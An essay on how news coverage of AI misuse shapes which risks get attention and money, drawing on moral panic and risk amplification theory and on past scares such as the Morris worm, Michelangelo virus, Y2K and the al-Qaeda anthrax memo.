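# Media coverage of AI misuse and its effect on which risks get priority

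## How alarm about a threat grows, and how to tell whether it is excessive

A warning about a technology can be false when someone makes it and become true three years later. Several warnings about criminal use of artificial intelligence (AI) followed roughly this pattern between 2023 and 2026, so it is hard to say whether the people who raised them were alarmist or just early.

Media coverage of AI misuse is the reporting of harm that people do, or might do, with AI systems, including chatbot-based fraud, deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) and hacking that software carries out with little human help. People who haven't encountered such misuse themselves learn about it from journalists, who mostly learn about it from claims-makers, meaning the security firms, AI laboratories, officials, campaigners and researchers who publicly assert that a threat exists. Some claims-makers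 sell protection against the threat they warn about, which is a reason to check their figures but doesn't make them wrong.

Nobody can guard against every harm, so it matters how news coverage affects a harm's risk priority, which is the share of attention, staff, money and law it receives relative to other harms. A harm that fills the news may rise in priority on its merits, or it may crowd out another harm by drawing away attention or money that the other one needed. Telling these apart requires judging how large the threat really was, and sociologists and risk researchers have argued for half a century over whether anyone can do that.

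### Moral panic

The best-known name for excessive alarm, "moral panic", comes from Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). Cohen, a sociologist, had studied how Britain reacted to scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at seaside resorts in the 1960s. One newspaper editor called the incidents "without parallel in English history", and people spread rumours that troop reinforcements were on the way. Five years later, hardly anyone thought about either group.

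Cohen generalised the episode into a sequence. People come to see a condition, person or group as a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in a stylised, stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians take a stand, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The authorities devise new ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. The condition then fades from view, or it gets worse and becomes more visible. People who use "moral panic" dismissively tend to forget that Cohen included the second outcome.

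*Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008), a survey of the field, notes that press coverage of the Mods and Rockers exaggerated what had happened, predicted worse to come, and turned the word "Mod" into a symbol of menace. In technology scares, prediction deserves the most scrutiny of the three, because a year without the predicted harm does not refute it.

The standard checklist comes from Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, two sociologists whose 1994 book *Moral Panics* lists five criteria. As Critcher sets them out:

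- *Concern*: people worry more than before about some group's behaviour, and the worry shows up in polls, news coverage and lobbying.
- *Hostility*: they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society. Cohen's name for such villains was "folk devils".
- *Consensus*: society as a whole, or at least some sizeable part of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- *Disproportion*: concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify.
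- *Volatility*: the alarm erupts suddenly and doesn't last.

Someone who follows the newspapers over time could check for concern, hostility, consensus and volatility. Judging disproportion requires knowledge of the harm itself, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda accept that the concept of moral panic depends on disproportion.

The concept of moral panic fits technology only loosely. Cohen did not count the British scare over "mad cow disease" as one, because people argued about the disease more as a technical risk than as a moral wrong. With a criminal chatbot such as WormGPT, which drew alarm in 2023, the villain might be the software, the seller or the company whose model it runs on. To cover such cases, a moral panic has to be defined broadly, as an episode in which many people treat a person, group or thing as a threat to society out of proportion to the harm it does. Some alarms still don't grow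 into panics. In 2002 Cohen listed computer hackers among the would-be panics that had some of the ingredients but never developed.

The main objection to calling alarm excessive is that if nobody knows the true risk, nobody can say that the reaction exceeds it. Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders argued in 2002, from the American reaction to LSD in the 1960s, that this difficulty made the concept of moral panic nearly useless. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, replied that they had also defended the fear of LSD as a reasonable response to a real danger. They could hardly claim both that concern and threat are impossible to compare and that the two matched in this case. This reply works against Cornwell and Linders, but not against a critic who claims only that no comparison is possible.

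Cohen went further in his own reply, in the introduction to the 2002 third edition of his book. He asked the reader to suppose that research had put the number of bogus asylum seekers at about 200 a year. Saying that the country was "flooded" with them would then be out of proportion. Anyone can check the factual claims in an alarm by ordinary methods, without a philosophical argument. But he conceded that nobody can turn symbolism and emotion into comparable statistics, and that choosing which panics to expose is itself political.

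That answer holds where the harm can be counted. It is weaker for AI misuse, where the dispute is often about something that has not happened yet. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, observes that arguments over proportion persist because people are judging a potential threat as well as actual conduct. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026), which argues for practical regulation of AI, shows this difficulty. It defines moral panic by disproportionate threat construction, then calls the fear of human extinction "clearly exaggerated" in a sentence that gives no probability of extinction. The fear may be exaggerated, but supporting that claim requires a probability estimate, or at least a range.

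Sceptics can also be wrong. Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, who has written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the alarm over child pornography on the web. Jenkins found a great deal of such material, much of it worse than most people imagine, and ended up trying to raise public concern.

*The Last Moral Panic*, published by Greco and Brown at the end of 2025, makes irrational belief part of the definition of a moral panic. This usefully separates the size of a threat from the grounds people had for believing in it. A warning based only on an advertisement remains poorly founded even if something similar happens three years later, and a careful forecast does not become a panic because the following year was quiet. Disproportion is therefore the gap between the level of alarm and the best estimate of the harm that could be made at the time.

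Where no decent estimate of a threat exists, Goode offers clues that the alarm may be excessive. False atrocity stories circulate, and people use words like "epidemic", "plague" and "unprecedented". Reporters present rare bad outcomes as typical and don't look for confirmation. Politicians propose suspending ordinary constitutional guarantees, and activists use the scare to promote their own causes. The LSD years provide good examples. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD more dangerous than the Vietnam War, and a shoddy 1967 paper in *Science* linking the drug to chromosome damage got far more attention than the careful refutation of 1971. These clues concern the quality of the talk, and they justify only a closer look because reporting on a real danger can also be sloppy.

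### How a warning travels

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) examined how information about hazards spreads, to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor can cause public uproar and heavy economic losses. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which a signal gets stronger or weaker at each relay. One of their cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, illustrates the framework.

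Alarm about a threat starts with an accident, a leak, the discovery of a polluted site, or just a report of such an event. At Three Mile Island, it started with a release of radioactivity that the researchers judged would probably kill nobody.

An event carries a signal, which is what it seems to reveal about the danger behind it. A train crash that kills many people carries a weak signal because everyone understands trains. But a small mishap in a reactor or a genetics laboratory carries a strong one if people conclude that the operators don't understand or can't control the technology, and that worse will follow. Events involving new technologies carry a strong signal almost by default.

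Information about a threat passes through the scientists who assess the risk, the agency in charge, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders and friends. Each of them filters what they receive, interprets it, attaches values to it and sends out a new version, so a message can grow both when it is received and when it is passed on. A large volume of information adds to the alarm, whether or not the content is accurate. Open disagreement among experts, drama, and symbols such as the mushroom cloud also add to it. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report circulated that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk grew in the retelling.

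People then judge the news by rules of thumb and group loyalties, and they may shun a place or product that has picked up a stigma. Their response has secondary effects, such as lost sales, liability costs, new rules, and distrust of other technologies. The Three Mile Island accident devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. Some secondary effects increased the physical danger. Operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although those are the riskiest phases of running one. Kasperson and colleagues also imagine a disgruntled worker who copies an accident through sabotage, an early description of an attention hazard, the danger that publicity about a method of harm leads offenders to pursue it.

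Attention and alarm can also shrink, which is called attenuation. The examples from 1988 are indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins (carcinogens that moulds produce) in peanut butter. Researchers had documented all of these hazards well, but the public took little interest. Attenuation is useful, since no one could function while worrying about everything, but it also gets in the way of precautions. Amplification is therefore best used as a neutral word for the growth of attention and alarm as a report passes through sources, media and institutions. They may end up above or below the level the threat warrants.

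The framework makes it hard to call an alarm excessive. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk apart from the social response to it, and they count lost trust and regulatory costs as part of the damage. They have a point, because counting only deaths would have missed nearly all the effects of the Three Mile Island accident. But if the costs of the reaction count as costs of the event, any alarm can be justified by the reaction it causes. It is safer to count the harm that attackers do separately from the costs of the response.

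Public alarm can also skew expert risk assessments, which makes them less reliable for judging whether that alarm is excessive. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. The public was intensely worried about contaminated food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source. Politicians, reporters and the public then heard about contaminated food and water but nothing about the air.

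Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, repeat a long-standing complaint that the field has no clear criteria for judging whether amplification has occurred. Most earlier studies had followed a single scare, but this team searched for general risk vocabulary, gathered 271,854 US news articles from 2000 to 2021, and compared 14 standout events with ordinary risk news. They found that COVID-19 coverage reduced coverage of other risks. This is good evidence that one threat can crowd others out of the news, but it does not show whether budgets follow the news.

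Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people and officials consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in 1972. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the key issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, and found a correlation of about 0.97 between the voters' answers and the emphasis in the news. The correlation doesn't establish that coverage influenced the voters, since editors also respond to their readers' interests.

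An availability cascade, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in 1999, is a chain reaction of repetition. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When one person voices a fear, others who know little about it take the statement as evidence and repeat it, and each repetition makes the danger easier to recall. Some join in to protect their reputations, because doubters look callous or foolish. Eventually dozens of sources may agree while all relying on a single origin, so it helps to trace a statistic back to its source and count the independent observations behind it.

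*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) summarises the psychologist Amy Orben's cycle of technology panics in four stages. Concern grows about a new technology that people blame for a worrying change in society. Politicians respond by paying for research. Researchers start from scratch and ignore the work on earlier technologies. Then a new panic restarts the cycle. The model suits worries about what a technology does to its own users, as with radio or social media. It does not account for criminals, who learn and adapt, so a criminal threat that researchers rightly found to be small may later grow.

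### Capability, adoption and damage

Arguments about AI misuse often go wrong by treating evidence of capability, adoption and damage as the same thing. Capability is what a tool can do, adoption is whether offenders use it, and damage is the harm that results. A researcher who gets a chatbot to write a working virus has shown capability. Chat logs from a criminal gang may show adoption. Showing damage requires evidence such as bank losses, stolen records or a hospital that had to turn patients away.

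A successful demonstration of an AI tool doesn't show that criminals will use it or that they will succeed with it. The tool may be more expensive, less reliable or more trouble than their existing methods, and the demonstration may have targeted an undefended system. Criminals who do adopt the tool may still fail because filters catch their messages or banks block the payments. Criminals may also be using a tool even when investigators find no sign of it, because victims may not be able to tell how the attacker worked. A fraudulent email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

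Even when offenders use AI to do real damage, they might have done some or all of it without AI. Uplift is the harm a tool makes possible beyond what offenders could already do. Suppose a gang defrauds 40 people a month, then buys a chatbot and defrauds 46. A headline could truthfully report 46 victims of AI-assisted fraud, but the uplift is six. If the chatbot instead lets a complete novice defraud ten people, the uplift is ten, even though the headline number is smaller.

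Warnings are hard to date accurately, largely because one warning can combine several claims. "Criminals are using AI to break into companies" means that AI can help with break-ins and that criminals use it for them, and it implies that the break-ins do damage. Each of these can become true in a different year. AI may be able to help while hardly any criminals use it, and the same warning can go from false to true when a cheaper or better model makes it worthwhile for more of them.

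### What alarm does to a security budget

All the numbers in this example are invented. A country spends a total of $40 million a year defending against two harms. Harm A is AI-run hacking, which is new and makes headlines, and harm B is invoice fraud, which is old and gets no headlines. With no defence, A would cost $80 million a year and B $320 million. Each $10 million of annual spending on a harm halves its remaining loss.

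The best division puts $10 million into A and $30 million into B, which leaves losses of $40 million from each. Suppose an alarm about A leads officials to move $10 million from B to A while the total budget stays fixed. Losses from A fall by $20 million, but losses from B rise by $40 million, so the country is $20 million worse off.

Alarm can also bring in new money, and then the result depends on where the money comes from and where it goes.

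| Response to the alarm ($ million a year) | Spent on A | Spent on B | Loss from A | Loss from B | Losses plus spending | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 120 | – |
| 10 moved from B to A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 140 | 20 worse |
| 20 of new money, all for A | 30 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 110 | 10 better |
| 10 of new money for A, and 10 moved from B | 30 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 140 | 20 worse |

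In the favourable case, the legislature finds an extra $20 million, gives it all to A and leaves B's money alone. Losses fall by $30 million, for a net gain of $10 million. A less alarmed government would have split the new money evenly and gained $20 million, so favouring A forfeits half the possible gain. Without the alarm, though, there might have been no new money. In the unfavourable case, the legislature adds $10 million for A and officials move another $10 million from B to A. Losses to crime then rise from $80 million to $90 million, even though the country spends more on security than before.

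The two defences often overlap, although the arithmetic assumes they don't. For example, a rule that staff must confirm every large payment by telephone works against both deepfaked voices and forged invoices. Spending prompted by alarm does less harm when it goes to measures like this.

The favourable case also assumes that A is as big as people feared. Suppose its undefended cost is $8 million a year instead of $80 million. The extra $20 million then prevents only $3 million of losses, so the country loses $17 million overall. But suppose the money paid for something lasting, such as repairs to old software, that didn't need paying for again each year. If A grew tenfold in the fourth year, the repairs would save $3 million in each of the first three years and $30 million in the fourth, or $39 million in total. The spending would then have saved $19 million more than it cost, even though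 the alarm was out of proportion when it began.

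## Earlier technology scares and what they left behind, 1983 to 2012

Computer security and biodefence had scares long before people worried about criminals using chatbots. Enough time has passed since those of 1983 to 2012 to compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Several forecasts were badly wrong but still led to something useful, which suggests that a warning shouldn't be judged only by whether it came true.

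### WarGames and the first computer crime laws

In *WarGames*, a film released in June 1983, a teenager uses his home computer to dial into a military system and almost starts a nuclear war. The film frightened President Ronald Reagan, who watched it at Camp David that weekend, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. A few days later, at a White House meeting that MEL Magazine dates to 8 June, he retold the plot to cabinet members and congressmen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether anyone could do this in real life. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and 15 months later Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of the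 government's telecommunications and computers.

New America and MEL Magazine both took this story from Kaplan's book on the history of cyber war, so the retellings don't corroborate each other. If Kaplan has it right, though, the week in between is the important part, because someone in a position to find out used it to check an alarm that had begun with a piece of fiction.

The case is weaker for the common claim that the film also led to America's computer crime laws, because Congress had been trying to write one for years. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that worked for Congress, traced the history in *Computer Crime* (1986). In 1976 federal auditors identified 69 computer-related crimes affecting government programmes, with losses of over $2 million. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a bill the next year, but it failed in two successive Congresses, partly because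 members thought it expanded federal jurisdiction too far. Then came reports of teenagers getting into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center. The Congress that sat in 1983 and 1984 considered at least ten computer crime measures and, in its final hours, passed a narrow one. It made it a felony to gain unauthorised access to classified information on a computer, and a misdemeanour to do the same with information held by banks or the federal government. The office attributed part of the momentum to media reports about hackers, so the coverage seems to have sped up a law that Congress was already working on.

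The same analysts thought the coverage focused on the wrong people. They had no doubt that "the significance of teenaged hackers has been overblown". Many of the break-ins had done little damage, and better passwords or similar precautions would have stopped others. Security experts were nearly unanimous that employees with authorised access were the larger danger. But the 1984 act dealt mainly with trespass, and an employee with a valid password is not obviously trespassing. Some of the big damage figures for hacking also mistakenly counted the cost of the reaction as part of the harm, by including bad publicity or security measures that the owners arguably should have bought beforehand.

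Congress followed up with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. In their criticism that year, the analysts had also cautioned that outside attacks might become more serious as telecommunications linked more computers. The attacks did become more serious two years later, in 1988.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm on the internet, which was then mainly a network for researchers. A worm runs on its own and copies itself from machine to machine, whereas a virus inserts itself into a host (Reynolds, *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, 1989). According to a report by Congress's auditors (GAO, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management*, 1989), the worm had reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the network's roughly 60,000 computers within hours and disrupted most major US research centres. University experts cleared it from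 most sites in two days. It apparently did no permanent damage, though the auditors thought that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

Here the damage came first, and the people who dealt with it also designed the remedy. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), William Scherlis and Stephen Squires spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating efforts at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and agreed they never wanted to do it again. Scherlis wrote a memo to the head of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 13 December, less than six weeks after the worm, DARPA (1988) announced the team under a different name, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), with its coordination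 centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. DARPA meant it to serve internet researchers directly and to be a prototype for similar teams elsewhere.

CERT filled an obvious gap, since nobody had been responsible during the outbreak for telling sites what was happening or getting repairs to them. The auditors still wanted something with broader authority, and they had reason to, because a response team can announce a fix but can't make a university apply it. In later break-ins, intruders got into several internet computers through a known flaw. In one case the vendor hadn't supplied the repair, and in another the vendor had supplied it but nobody had installed it.

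The auditors also worried that the 1986 act was untested against viruses and left some of its terms undefined, but prosecutors used it against Morris and won. Congress had passed the act partly because of overblown stories about teenagers, and it was already in place when a young man did disrupt the internet. Without those stories, it might have come later.

### Michelangelo

Roger Riordan, an Australian antivirus expert, discovered the Michelangelo virus in February 1991 (Cluley, 2012, *Memories of the Michelangelo virus*). It spread on infected disks and destroyed a computer's data on 6 March, the artist's birthday, so newspapers had a famous name and a deadline to report. In 1992, the *Washington Post* warned, "Deadly Virus Set to Wreak Havoc Tomorrow".

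George Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't*, a post-mortem for a journalism review, traced the estimate that a virus threatened five million computers back to John McAfee, whose company made one of the leading antivirus programs. McAfee objected to how reporters had used the figure. "I said, '50,000 to 5 million, take your pick,' and they did," he told Smith. Reuters and the Associated Press reported the top of that range worldwide.

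McAfee said that he had based the projection on a study that found the Michelangelo virus on 15 per cent of the computers at 600 sites. Fifteen per cent of the more than 35 million computers in the United States is a little over five million, so the headline figure looks like a straight extrapolation from those sites, which would be sound only if they were typical. If any of them had come to a researcher's notice because they already had a virus, the estimate would be far too high. A product manager at one of McAfee's competitors gave the Associated Press the same figure in February. Readers could easily have taken that as a second opinion, but nothing suggests that she had made a separate count. By 2 March the forecast had fallen to about one million, according to Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us*.

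Charles Rutstein, a widely quoted researcher at a security consulting group, said he had given reporters a much lower estimate before 6 March, of no more than 10,000 infected machines worldwide. On the day, a CNN crew waited outside McAfee's offices for a disaster that didn't come. Reporters who tried to count the victims found a few thousand, including 2,400 at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. A spokesman there said that only 400 machines had any virus and few of those had Michelangelo. McAfee later put the total at 10,000, guessing that the calls he had received from victims, about 500, represented 5 per cent of it.

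Some reporters and vendors credited the publicity with preventing a disaster. A *USA Today* journalist told Smith that "everyone's PC would have crashed" without it. Publicity must have saved some data, since people who scanned their disks and found the virus could remove it in time. But nobody seems to have counted those people. To prevent damage on anything like the advertised scale, millions of owners would have had to find and delete the virus in a few weeks without leaving much trace, so Rutstein's low forecast is a simpler explanation.

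The Michelangelo scare left no law or institution, but it sold software. Trend Micro's *The Michelangelo Virus, 25 Years Later* recalls that IBM reported stores selling out of its antivirus products, and that later research found other viruses far more often than Michelangelo. Trend Micro sells antivirus software, so it has an interest in showing that the scare did some good, but a scanner bought because of Michelangelo could also catch more common viruses. McAfee complained that the scare had cost him money in the short term, because his company let people try its program on trust and the calls came from users who hadn't paid.

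Smith also worried that journalists who felt that vendors had fooled them might ignore a more serious virus later, and that the publicity would encourage virus writers, who love attention.

### The year 2000 bug

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900 and get date calculations wrong. Anyone who read the code could see the fault, but people disagreed about how much would break and how much it was worth spending to find out beforehand.

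Preparing computers for the year 2000 cost a great deal. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected estimates of the cost, which vary widely even for the same country.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | 8.34 |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about 100 |
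| International Data Corporation | United States | 134 |
| Gartner Group | United States | 150–225 |
| International Data Corporation | World | 320 |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | 500 |

Much of this spending came out of existing computing budgets, and the Commerce Department noted that some firms were only bringing forward purchases they would have made eventually.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Senate committee's list of faults includes late Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, trouble with emergency telephone lines in several places, a degraded spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. Companies and governments fixed most of the faults quickly. The committee concluded that the threat had been real and the spending had been necessary.

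The people who judged the Y2K repairs had urged them in the first place, and nobody else assessed the work very strictly. A House subcommittee also concluded that the federal money hadn't been wasted. According to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000), its members didn't really know, but took the scale of corporate spending as a sign that the repairs were needed. That is weak evidence, because companies had heard the same warnings as the government. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* found that no government, private or academic body had gone back to examine the question, and suggested that everyone was a little embarrassed.

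For sceptics, the best evidence comes from abroad. Most analysts agreed that the United States had spent more per person than Italy, Spain or Russia, and those countries had few failures too. The committee itself called the low level of disruption overseas "somewhat surprising". Its explanations don't all support the same conclusion:

- Countries that started late could use American tools and experience, so their repairs were quicker and cheaper. If so, some of the American spending protected other people.
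- Multinational companies had made repairs at their foreign sites and pushed their host countries to prepare.
- Some organisations just set their computers' clocks back, or switched to manual operation and kept extra staff on hand. That suggests a cheaper approach would have worked in at least some places.
- Nobody had known much about how automated or how prepared other countries were. In other words, the gloomy forecasts for them were partly guesswork.

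The senators added that American systems were more interconnected than most, and so cost more to repair. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, told the international coordinating centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said there had been more problems overseas than the press reported because people were too embarrassed to mention them. Comparing countries is still the best natural experiment available, but these differences in systems and reporting weaken it.

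A successful warning is hard to tell from a false one because both can end in a quiet day. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking the Y2K bug was equally likely to be grave or trivial. In a country that repaired its computers, the chance of a quiet New Year might be 90 per cent if the bug was grave and 95 per cent if it was trivial. A quiet day then lowers the probability of a grave bug only from 50 per cent to 49. In a country thought to have repaired nothing, a grave bug might leave only a 20 per cent chance of a quiet day. If that is right, a quiet day lowers the probability to 17 per cent. But if the country had in fact made many hurried repairs in December, so that the chance was really 60 per cent, the probability falls only to 39 per cent. Most of the argument about Italy and Russia is over which of these last two cases they resemble.

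The Y2K warnings are better judged by the evidence available beforehand than by what happened on 1 January 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent, a rate at least 2,000 times lower. People who paid for repairs in 1998 were therefore acting on a reasonable estimate that later proved wrong, but predictions of widespread machinery breakdowns were harder to justify by New Year's Eve 1999. The chip tests did not refute the separate warning about ordinary software.

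The spending on the Y2K bug had some useful results. Many organisations found they had no accurate list of their computer systems and had to make one. Some documented old software for the first time or replaced it. Congress passed an act in 1998 that limited the liability of companies sharing information about the bug in good faith, and another in 1999 to discourage frivolous lawsuits. More than 20 working groups brought federal agencies together with trade associations. These results would have had some value even if the bug had been trivial, but probably less than the $100 billion spent.

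### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

The committee had already chosen hacking, "cyber theft/terrorism and information warfare", as its next concern. In January 2000 witnesses told the House subcommittee that the government needed a similar spending effort on security. Over the next decade officials increasingly described the danger as a single catastrophic attack. At a 2010 hearing Senator Carl Levin compared the potential effects of cyberattacks to those of weapons of mass destruction. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country.

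Brito and Watkins had already called this kind of talk threat inflation in *Loving the Cyber Bomb* (2011). They compared it to the claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion and to the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when American officials overestimated the Soviet air force. They noted that defence contractors and officials stood to gain from the alarm. In the 2012 version of their article, they asked for a better justification for the growing resources devoted to cyber threats. In an article quoted in Reason's *OMG! Cyber War! Cyber War! We're Doomed! (Or Not.)*, they also blamed the press for uncritical reporting.

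In a 2011 paper, "Beyond Cyber Doom", the communication scholar Sean Lawson compared the doom scenarios with past blackouts, natural disasters and bombing campaigns. The scenarios assume that society soon fails when infrastructure does, but Lawson found that people mostly cope. This argument seems stronger than Brito and Watkins's. They could show that officials hadn't published good evidence, but officials might have kept some secret. Lawson's objection would hold even if the hackers were as capable as Panetta feared.

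"OMG Cyber!" (2014), by Robert Lee and Thomas Rid, argues that hype makes for bad security policy whether or not the threat is real.

The critics were less independent of each other than the number of papers suggests. Technology Liberation Front's *Cybersecurity Threat Inflation Watch* (2012) shows that Brito and Watkins worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, and that the institute also published Lawson's paper and another on "technopanics". An institute sceptical of regulation has its own reasons to doubt a threat that would justify more regulation.

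*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on the CITP Blog, agreed that the subject deserved a debate but said that Brito and Watkins had reached the wrong conclusions. Defenders of the warnings could also point to the recent example of Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010 and that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Stuxnet was strong evidence that software could break machinery, at least if a government with a lot of time and money built it. It was little help in judging whether anyone was both able and willing to do the same to American trains, and even less in estimating how many people would die.

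No cyber Pearl Harbor had happened by the end of 2012. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to part of Ukraine, showing that the officials had been right that such an attack was possible. Engineers restored the power within hours, a quick recovery of the kind Lawson had predicted.

Panetta used this rhetoric to press Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, but the Senate blocked the bill the following month. In February 2013, President Barack Obama issued an executive order that led to a voluntary framework of basic security practices for companies. Those that follow it identify their systems, protect them, and plan how to detect and recover from attacks, whether or not those attacks would be catastrophic.

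### Al-Qaeda's memo and the attention hazard

These cases all concern how alarm affected defenders. Alarm can also affect attackers, and the usual example is a message from 1999.

After the fall of the Taliban in 2001, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that had reportedly belonged to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. *Revisiting Al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) quotes a message of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri to Atif about biological weapons. Al-Zawahiri wrote that despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly expressing worry that they were easy to make. The two men started a weapons programme the following month.

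Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the enemy in question may have been William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Someone allegedly found a photograph of this in Afghanistan. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, gave a different account, in which al-Qaeda took an interest after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the Tokyo attack was among the events that had alarmed Western officials. Osama bin Laden had also declared in 1998, months before al-Zawahiri wrote, that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty.

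The message is good evidence that Western alarm had some influence, since its writer had no obvious reason to credit the West falsely. It doesn't show that al-Qaeda would have had no programme without that alarm, but the claim has grown stronger with repetition. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) states without qualification that American concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its programme.

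In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) used the term "attention hazard" for the danger that discussing a harmful idea will draw attackers to it, and argued that this danger exists even when the idea is already public. An attacker who wants the best way to do harm has a great many options to search through. When defenders talk mostly about one of them, they do some of that searching for the attacker. Their discussion is more useful to an attacker when they are good at identifying their own worst weaknesses.

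Bostrom limits his analysis to true information, but what al-Zawahiri picked up was partly false, since the weapons were not easy to make. His programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The first scientist it recruited failed to get what he needed, al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000, and al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory after the American-led invasion. Aum Shinrikyo had much more money, but its biological attacks also failed. The exaggeration may even have done some good by leading al-Qaeda to pursue weapons it couldn't make. Relying on that would be unwise, because a method too hard for one group may be within reach of a better-equipped one, or of the same group ten years later.

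Withholding information can also do harm. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea make it look valuable. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who in 2013 withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new toxin, because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. This also limited how many groups could look for a treatment, and when other laboratories got to test the material, their results contradicted the original alarm. Lewis and colleagues think the right policy depends partly on who the attackers are. If there are only a few sophisticated attackers, they probably know already, so publishing mostly helps defenders. Publicity is riskier when there are a large number of unskilled attackers, because many of them would never have thought of the idea themselves.

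The US government meanwhile spent heavily on defence against bioterrorism, mainly in response to letters containing anthrax that killed five people in the autumn of 2001. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, an insider with authorised access. The Office of Technology Assessment had tried to get Congress to consider this kind of culprit in computing. But most of the public argument was about foreign terrorists. Senator Bill Frist, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, called bioterrorism "the greatest existential threat we have in the world today" and wanted a research effort bigger than the Manhattan Project.

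Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, found that the US government had appropriated almost $30 billion within four years "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis". A specialist with decades in the field, he blamed part of the exaggeration on officials calling every use of a biological weapon "bioterrorism", which let them unknowingly attribute the abilities of a state programme to a terrorist cell. Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) highlights another of his examples, a 2001 exercise called Dark Winter, in which smallpox spread from person to person at about three times its historical average rate. Leitenberg thought that the United States was using most of its relevant resources to prepare for the wrong contingency, and that a natural flu pandemic was more likely. He was right to expect a pandemic, though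 the one that came in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus.

### Why some defences outlasted the scare

The accuracy of a forecast explains surprisingly little about whether the response to it was useful. The top estimate for the Michelangelo virus was 500 times McAfee's own later count, but the software people bought still worked against other viruses. Leitenberg's opponents could point to a real attack but, if he is right, still bought the wrong things.

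Whether somebody had examined the weakness itself mattered more. Vessey took a week to find out whether outsiders could get into military computers. After the Morris worm, auditors could identify the software flaws, the poor passwords and the lack of a coordinator. Programmers worried about the year 2000 could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. People who have examined a weakness this way can tell which repairs to pay for and when to stop, as the chip tests of late 1999 show. An official who describes a city without power, or an epidemic that starts with one terrorist, is describing a consequence, and engineers can't do much about it until someone works out how it would happen.

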